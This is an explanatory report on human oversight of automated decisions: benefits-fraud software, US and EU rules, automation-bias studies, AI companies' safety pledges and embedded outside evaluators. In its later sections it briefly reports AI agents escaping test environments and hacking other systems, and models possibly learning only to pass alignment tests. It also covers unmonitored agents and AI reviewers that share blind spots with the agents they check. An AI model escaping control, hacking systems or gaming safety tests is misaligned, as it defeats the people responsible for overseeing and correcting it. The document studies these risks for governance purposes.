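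The investigators' fraud findings were wrong 44% of the time, which is a terrible error rate for such accusations but about half the computer's. This suggests that a human check helped, though the evidence is weak because the computer may have sent the investigators a different kind of case.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's earlier progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), suggests why the investigators did so badly. It covers 14,454 of the cases in which staff played some part. The agency reversed 6,872 of them, and 72% of the reversed findings had relied on wages averaged over a quarter. The staff were apparently using the same bad method as the computer, or accepting its results. More time per case wouldn't have fixed that unless they also had the authority to reject the method and ask the employer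 for weekly figures.

### The American memorandum

Kohl notes that Department of Labor guidance has since barred states from letting such software decide unemployment claims without human review. Federal agencies must follow a broader rule, memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, defined as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on people. Software that decides who gets a federal benefit would normally qualify.

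*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) sets out the minimum practices for these systems. Before using one, an agency must test it and write an assessment of its purpose, data, costs and likely effects. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its staff, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. The memorandum drops some protections from the 2024 version it replaced, including the right to opt out in some cases and a duty to notify the public in plain language.

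Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet the memorandum's requirements. But an agency has three ways to keep a system running without meeting every requirement. It can run the system as a small pilot project, which is exempt from the full requirements. It can decide that the AI's output isn't a "principal basis" for the decision, perhaps because an employee clicks to confirm it. Or its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to the agency's work.

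Langevin considers these waivers more permissive than the earlier ones, but Just Security's *The Nuts and Bolts of Enforcing AI Guardrails* quotes almost the same words about an unacceptable impediment from the 2024 memorandum, so the weakness isn't new. The definition may matter more than the waivers. Just Security compares it with a New York City law that requires employers to audit hiring software for bias but lets them judge whether the software plays a large enough part in the decision. Researchers found that fewer than 5% of 391 employers had posted an audit. They blamed the discretion the law gave employers, though some employers that posted no audit may not have used such software.

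The officials who grant waivers also have reasons to approve them. Many hold another job in the agency, such as running its computer systems, and are responsible for both promoting and controlling AI. Reporting waivers to the budget office keeps them from being secret, but that office is also telling agencies to adopt AI faster. NASA's technical authorities are better protected from pressure to approve waivers because they don't answer to the manager whose project needs one.

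There seems to be no public, government-wide count of how many systems agencies had stopped, repaired or exempted when the April deadline passed. Langevin's survey of four agencies, published a month before the deadline, found that the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration hadn't disclosed whether they had any waivers. The Department of Labor and a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., expected to need none, though the small agency was still writing its procedure for granting them.

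There are good reasons to doubt that every agency was ready. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which fewer than 40% of the actions required by earlier federal AI rules could be verified. Agencies also reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Meanwhile, the federal civilian workforce shrank by roughly a tenth in 2025. Some of the people who left must have been reviewers or the specialists who write impact assessments, though nobody appears to have counted them.

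An agency that met the deadline could still lose its reviewers a month later. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, reviewed the literature and interviewed civil servants who work with AI. They found that public bodies tend to rely on separate compliance units and occasional approvals instead of continuous supervision. An official who signs an assessment in March may have no reason to reopen it in June, even if half the reviewers have left by then.

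### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that makes a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Its high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that the people overseeing it can do so effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

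Article 26 requires the user of a system, such as a benefits office, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the user has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities. A user that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but each member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies.

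The Act is stricter about *remote biometric identification*, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If only one qualified person is on duty, the match can't be used, so the rule is fail-closed and comes close to a staffing floor. But if lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate, national or EU law can lift it for police, border, migration and asylum work, which are among the most likely uses.

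These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. Amendments adopted that year postponed them to December 2, 2027, for most uses on the high-risk list, including public benefits, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Supporters of the delay argued, fairly, that the technical standards weren't ready, but the delay means a European benefits office can cut its reviewers in 2026 without breaking Article 26.

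Neither the American memorandum nor the EU Act sets a minimum time per case, a number of reviewers or a cap on volume. Article 26 of the Act explicitly leaves users free to organise their own resources. A benefits office that gave one trained employee 10,000 decisions a day would probably struggle to argue that it had provided the "necessary support", but a regulator or court would have to rule against it. In the hypothetical review office, 3.6 minutes per case might satisfy both texts.

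The EU AI Act might not have covered Robodebt. Its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, such as Robodebt's rule of dividing a year's income by 26. EU data protection law separately restricts decisions made wholly by computer, so a European Robodebt would have faced some legal limit. A government that wants to prevent a repeat should write rules that cover all automated decisions, not only those made with AI.

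### Do busy reviewers catch errors?

Experiments give some support for limits on workload, though few of them involve benefits staff. In a 1993 study, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do three tasks at once in a flight simulator, including watching for failures in an automated engine monitor. Participants caught only about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about 82% when its reliability kept changing. People who had only the monitoring to do performed much better. Busy overseers are therefore likely to miss failures in a dependable system, and organisations that automate to save staff tend to end up with both busy overseers and dependable systems.

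More recent evidence on time pressure is mixed. In 2024 Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their results overall, but in 7% of cases they abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. The sample was small, and a short online test can't reproduce months of working through a backlog.

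Reviewers can perform poorly even when they aren't rushed. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
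| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right, so an office that replaced its senior reviewers with new ones might see no change in its results until the system made a mistake. Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Gaube and colleagues point out that human overseers can also introduce their own errors and biases.

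These studies don't support a universal number of minutes per case. A reviewer may need 30 seconds to spot a wrong date of birth and an hour to reconstruct someone's earnings from five years ago. An office could measure what its reviewers catch by slipping cases with known errors into the queue, as airport security does when it projects fake images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. If reviewers caught fewer than, say, 80% of the planted errors, the office would have to send them fewer cases until they improved. Reviewers might learn to recognise the planted cases, and managers might make them too easy, so someone outside the office should choose them.

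## AI companies' safety commitments under competitive pressure

Robodebt's victims could sue because the law had required proof of their income all along. Leading AI companies, however, have written most of their own safety rules, and a company that finds one too burdensome can publish a new version. These companies are growing fast, so the pressure on oversight comes less from budget cuts than from shortages of time and computing power, and from the fear that a rival will release a better model first.

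### The computing-power pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. AI researchers need computing power for almost any experiment. Few companies have included a number in a safety promise before or since.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI never came close to delivering the 20% and repeatedly turned down requests for more chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved the remaining members to other research groups.

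Outsiders couldn't check the pledge, because OpenAI had published neither the total amount of computing power nor a yearly schedule, and it could say that most of the safety team's share would come later. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because OpenAI could have kept it and still devoted a shrinking share of its computing power to safety. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of computing power and gives its safety team 20 of them, spread evenly over four years. If the company uses 1,000 units in the fourth year, the team's 5 units are 0.5% of that year's total.

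### Less time to test

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to assess its newest models from months to days. One person had six months to test GPT-4, released in 2023, while some testers of o3, a 2025 model, had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates.

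Six months of testing is probably too strict a standard. Companies now release models much more often, and each is similar to the last, so a shorter test may be enough for a small update. But the same company judges the size of the update and sets the release date.

Outside testers were still working quickly in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are likely to lose control of advanced AI, had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before Anthropic released it (METR, 2026). The model was one of Anthropic's most capable. METR ran a few of its own tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

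More time wouldn't have solved every problem. When METR (2026) tested the earlier Mythos 5 in June, it tried to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities using 38 of its hardest software tasks. It couldn't, and concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks. Testers without hard enough tasks can't do much with an extra month unless they spend it developing some.

Testing just before release can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception, cites an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident arose much earlier in development than the stage outside testers usually examine.

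### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the best-known attempt to make a company's safety promise binding. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities as it trained them. The policy as written was fail-closed, meaning that if a model was about to reach a level before the required safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay release until they were.

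Anthropic's safety policy affected how it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company applied its third level of protection because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed that level's security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders trying to steal the model.

In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. It now separates the steps it will take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and publishes a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. Anthropic said that a pause by one careful developer could let less careful ones set the pace, that tests for dangerous abilities often gave ambiguous results, and that governments had been slow to act. Jared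 Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to TIME, Anthropic would still consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant, but its own leaders would judge both conditions.

Kaplan's argument is reasonable. If five companies are roughly level, a pause by one of them reduces the total risk only a little, and that company may lose its influence. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause was valuable only if it would still apply when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic never publicly invoked the promise before dropping it.

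Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the revision among several reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to other decisions that had cost the company money, such as strict filters against biological weapons and a delay to Mythos. In the same week that it revised the policy, Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's demand to drop its two limits on military use, so it wasn't yielding to every pressure. But the policy's rules kept changing, and the contents list of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

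### If a rival goes first

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

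Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is looser. It describes some safeguards as industry-wide recommendations and warns that the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. This condition can apply even if no rival has released anything dangerous, and it doesn't set out steps like OpenAI's. Anthropic's earlier policy had a similar clause, under which the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

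The rationale for these clauses is that a second unsafe model adds little danger when attackers can already use the first. That may be true of any single adjustment. But suppose one company releases a model with weak safeguards, a second relaxes its own to slightly above that level, and a third compares itself with both. Each can honestly report a small increase in risk, while the least careful company sets the standard for all three. OpenAI's clause at least works like a public waiver, although OpenAI would be granting it to itself.

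### Reviewers who need permission

Companies have increasingly let outsiders check their claims. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The review therefore seems to have usefully improved the report, but it didn't delay a model's release.

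*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a second review published in October, covered Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The models' limited abilities also become a weaker reason for reassurance each time the company trains a better model.

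Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. But they worked only from the company's internal report and describe their review as fairly lightweight. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model was assessed in June, OpenAI could also have legally blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR (2026) warned readers not to treat that assessment as "robust formal oversight".

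### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei called on every leading AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would do so whatever the others did. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12.

Six METR employees now work at Anthropic with company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation,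 and the consulting firm Accenture.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is sensible, since publishing the details might speed up the race, but the redactions mean that readers can't check METR's conclusions.

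Even so, the access let an outsider read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report and reveal information the company hadn't volunteered. The public version said AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic thought it plausible that the factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

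OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. All four study how AI systems behave or work internally, and each has an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot gave assessors much more restricted access than Altman had promised. The table compares three of the arrangements.

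| Arrangement | Access | Right to publish | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | Anthropic can withdraw access |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact and request delays; Apollo may explain the limits of its work | It expires unless OpenAI renews it |
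| Transluce at OpenAI | On-site staff for six weeks, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can redact and request delays | It expires unless OpenAI renews it |

If OpenAI refuses to show Apollo Research something important, Apollo can tell the public that its work was incomplete. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency", and it is a useful protection that is easy to grant. Six weeks is a short time to learn how a large company tests its models, though Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot as an initial exercise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge but welcomes it because the partners are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

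METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has never accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but the companies do give it "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. Taking no money from the companies avoids the worst problem with the American banking regulators that depended on fees from the banks they supervised. It is less clear who pays for the other assessors' time at OpenAI.

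Evaluators can depend on AI companies in ways other than money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR's staff would meet the independence rules for accountants, thinks METR has too few people, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. Gyges was writing a month before Anthropic published its terms, but Anthropic can still revoke that authority, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

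Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. The Navy's submarine inspectors can ask for the test results on a particular weld, but nobody yet has an equally convincing test for a model's intentions. Even an assessor with complete access might therefore have to rely on judgment.

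### Delays and private doubts

OpenAI's safety committee has delayed releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. Kolter said the company hadn't pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised OpenAI's conversion to a more conventional company, calls this encouraging but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the delays happened. A three-day delay for a minor product would be much weaker evidence than a three-month delay for a flagship model.

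OpenAI's safety committee has stronger legal protection than most company safety bodies. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware kept the committee under the nonprofit parent and preserved the committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI's managers therefore can't abolish that power just by revising a policy.

Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that they had slowed some training to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. If so, they gave up something valuable without a law requiring it. But the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and slowing some training doesn't necessarily slow a company as a whole. Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,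 group says* (2026).

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

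These accounts are anonymous, and worried employees may be more likely than others to talk to reporters. The accounts still point to a gap in rules that apply only at release. A company could follow such a rule by not selling a dangerous model, yet still use thousands of copies of it for its own research. Employees can object or resign, but neither company seems to have given ordinary staff the power to stop a training run.

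### Laws that enforce a company's own plan

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law aimed at the safety of the most advanced models. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. The developer must also send the state reports of serious safety incidents and summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The law protects employees who report dangers.

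New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed that ban and brought the act close to California's law.

| Rule | Money and staff | Testing time | Halt | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
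| SB 53 | No minimum | No minimum | Only if the company's own framework requires one | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | No minimum | No minimum | Only if the company's own framework requires one | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU code of practice | "Appropriate" resources, with no amounts | Adequate time, with no binding minimum | Required if risk exceeds limits the company has set | Fines and market restrictions under the AI Act |
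| White House Accord | A safety team and an outside auditor, with no required size or budget | None | None | None, because the commitments are voluntary |

SB 53 stops a company from quietly ignoring its safety framework but allows the company to weaken it. If a company makes an important change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause would have met that standard easily. Companies can also choose which promises the law will enforce, and because the law punishes broken promises, they have a reason to promise less. Calvin complained that Anthropic had written a separate "frontier compliance framework" that was weaker than its scaling policy and had no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended this too as a matter of flexibility.

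The fines are tiny for companies of this size. Calvin's list also includes Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, and a $1 million fine is 0.0002% of that. Losing trust after being caught in a false statement would probably hurt a company more than the fine, especially with business customers.

There is still a good case for laws of this kind. If experts don't agree on how to test for loss of control, as Cotra argues, legislators would probably choose the wrong test, and companies would then have to keep using it. Incident reports and published frameworks also give the next legislature better evidence. But the laws may not last. Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Amodei later accepted that the company could have handled this better, according to Mowshowitz.

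Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July, which will require developers above the same $500 million threshold to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). The auditors will check whether a company followed the rules, though the company hires them. MINT Research also describes a pilot with Google in which the company couldn't see the evaluator's test questions, which should make it harder to train a model to pass.

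The European Union's code of practice is the only one of these documents that deals directly with resources. Companies that sign it agree that their management will give the people responsible for managing serious risks appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's superalignment team could have cited such a commitment, but "appropriate" is much easier to dispute than the 20% of computing power the team was promised. Signatories must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and not proceed if a model exceeds that limit.

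The code is voluntary, but it shows companies how to meet binding duties in the AI Act, which also contains the EU's rules on human oversight. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine large companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests, so the first cases may be about whether the rules apply.

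In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that the Act is ready for systems that work on their own for long periods. They argue that giving companies wide discretion could weaken its requirements, and that enforcement needs technical expertise that governments struggle to pay for. As with the nuclear regulator, a strong legal power may be of little use without enough qualified people to exercise it.

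The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, has the closest deadlines. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before the standards are set. A company could apparently meet the first deadline with a three-person safety team, and the deadlines themselves would not delay a model's release.

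### When AI does the overseeing

AI does a growing share of the work of building AI, which could leave too few people to check that work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can increase the need for oversight and reduce the amount available, because AI agents produce more experiments and code to review while the company needs fewer human researchers.

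Suppose 50 people review 1,000 code changes a week at 15 minutes each. Each person reviews 20 changes, which takes five hours. If AI agents raise the total to 5,000 and the company cuts the reviewers to 25, each person has 200 changes to review and needs 50 hours a week. The company can then slow the agents, shorten the reviews or let another AI system do most of them. Competition makes slowing the agents the least attractive choice.

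Using AI to review AI may be a reasonable choice. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents leave detailed logs and that software can monitor them continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with human employees. Automated checks may also be cheaper or better than human ones. Researchers freed from routine coding could spend more time on oversight, though they could equally use that time to build more capable models.

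The same paper explains how skill can disappear along with staff. Researchers who no longer write code or run experiments may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice a mistake. AI-generated results may also become harder to understand. An AI reviewer from the same company as the agents it watches could share their blind spots because of similar training. Two such checks might then fail together, as Rasmussen warned that defences can.

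Anthropic already relies partly on automated monitoring of its internal AI use, along with reviews of code changes and software that restricts what agents can reach. Its August report includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Claude may find real errors, but its review is hard to count as an independent check because the report is about the risks from models like Claude. Monitoring also works only where it is turned on. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's report disclosed a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

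Chan and colleagues propose measurements that would show whether oversight is keeping up. Companies could record how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, what each agent has permission to do, and how often AI systems try to subvert controls. Counting the errors that earlier reviews missed may be the most informative measure, but it also takes the most work. Companies could share sensitive figures confidentially with auditors or governments.

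The paper also raises the possibility of governments requiring a minimum level of human involvement in AI research, which would be a staffing floor for AI companies. As at Peach Bottom, a head count wouldn't show whether those people were doing the job, and they might approve whatever an AI reviewer had passed.
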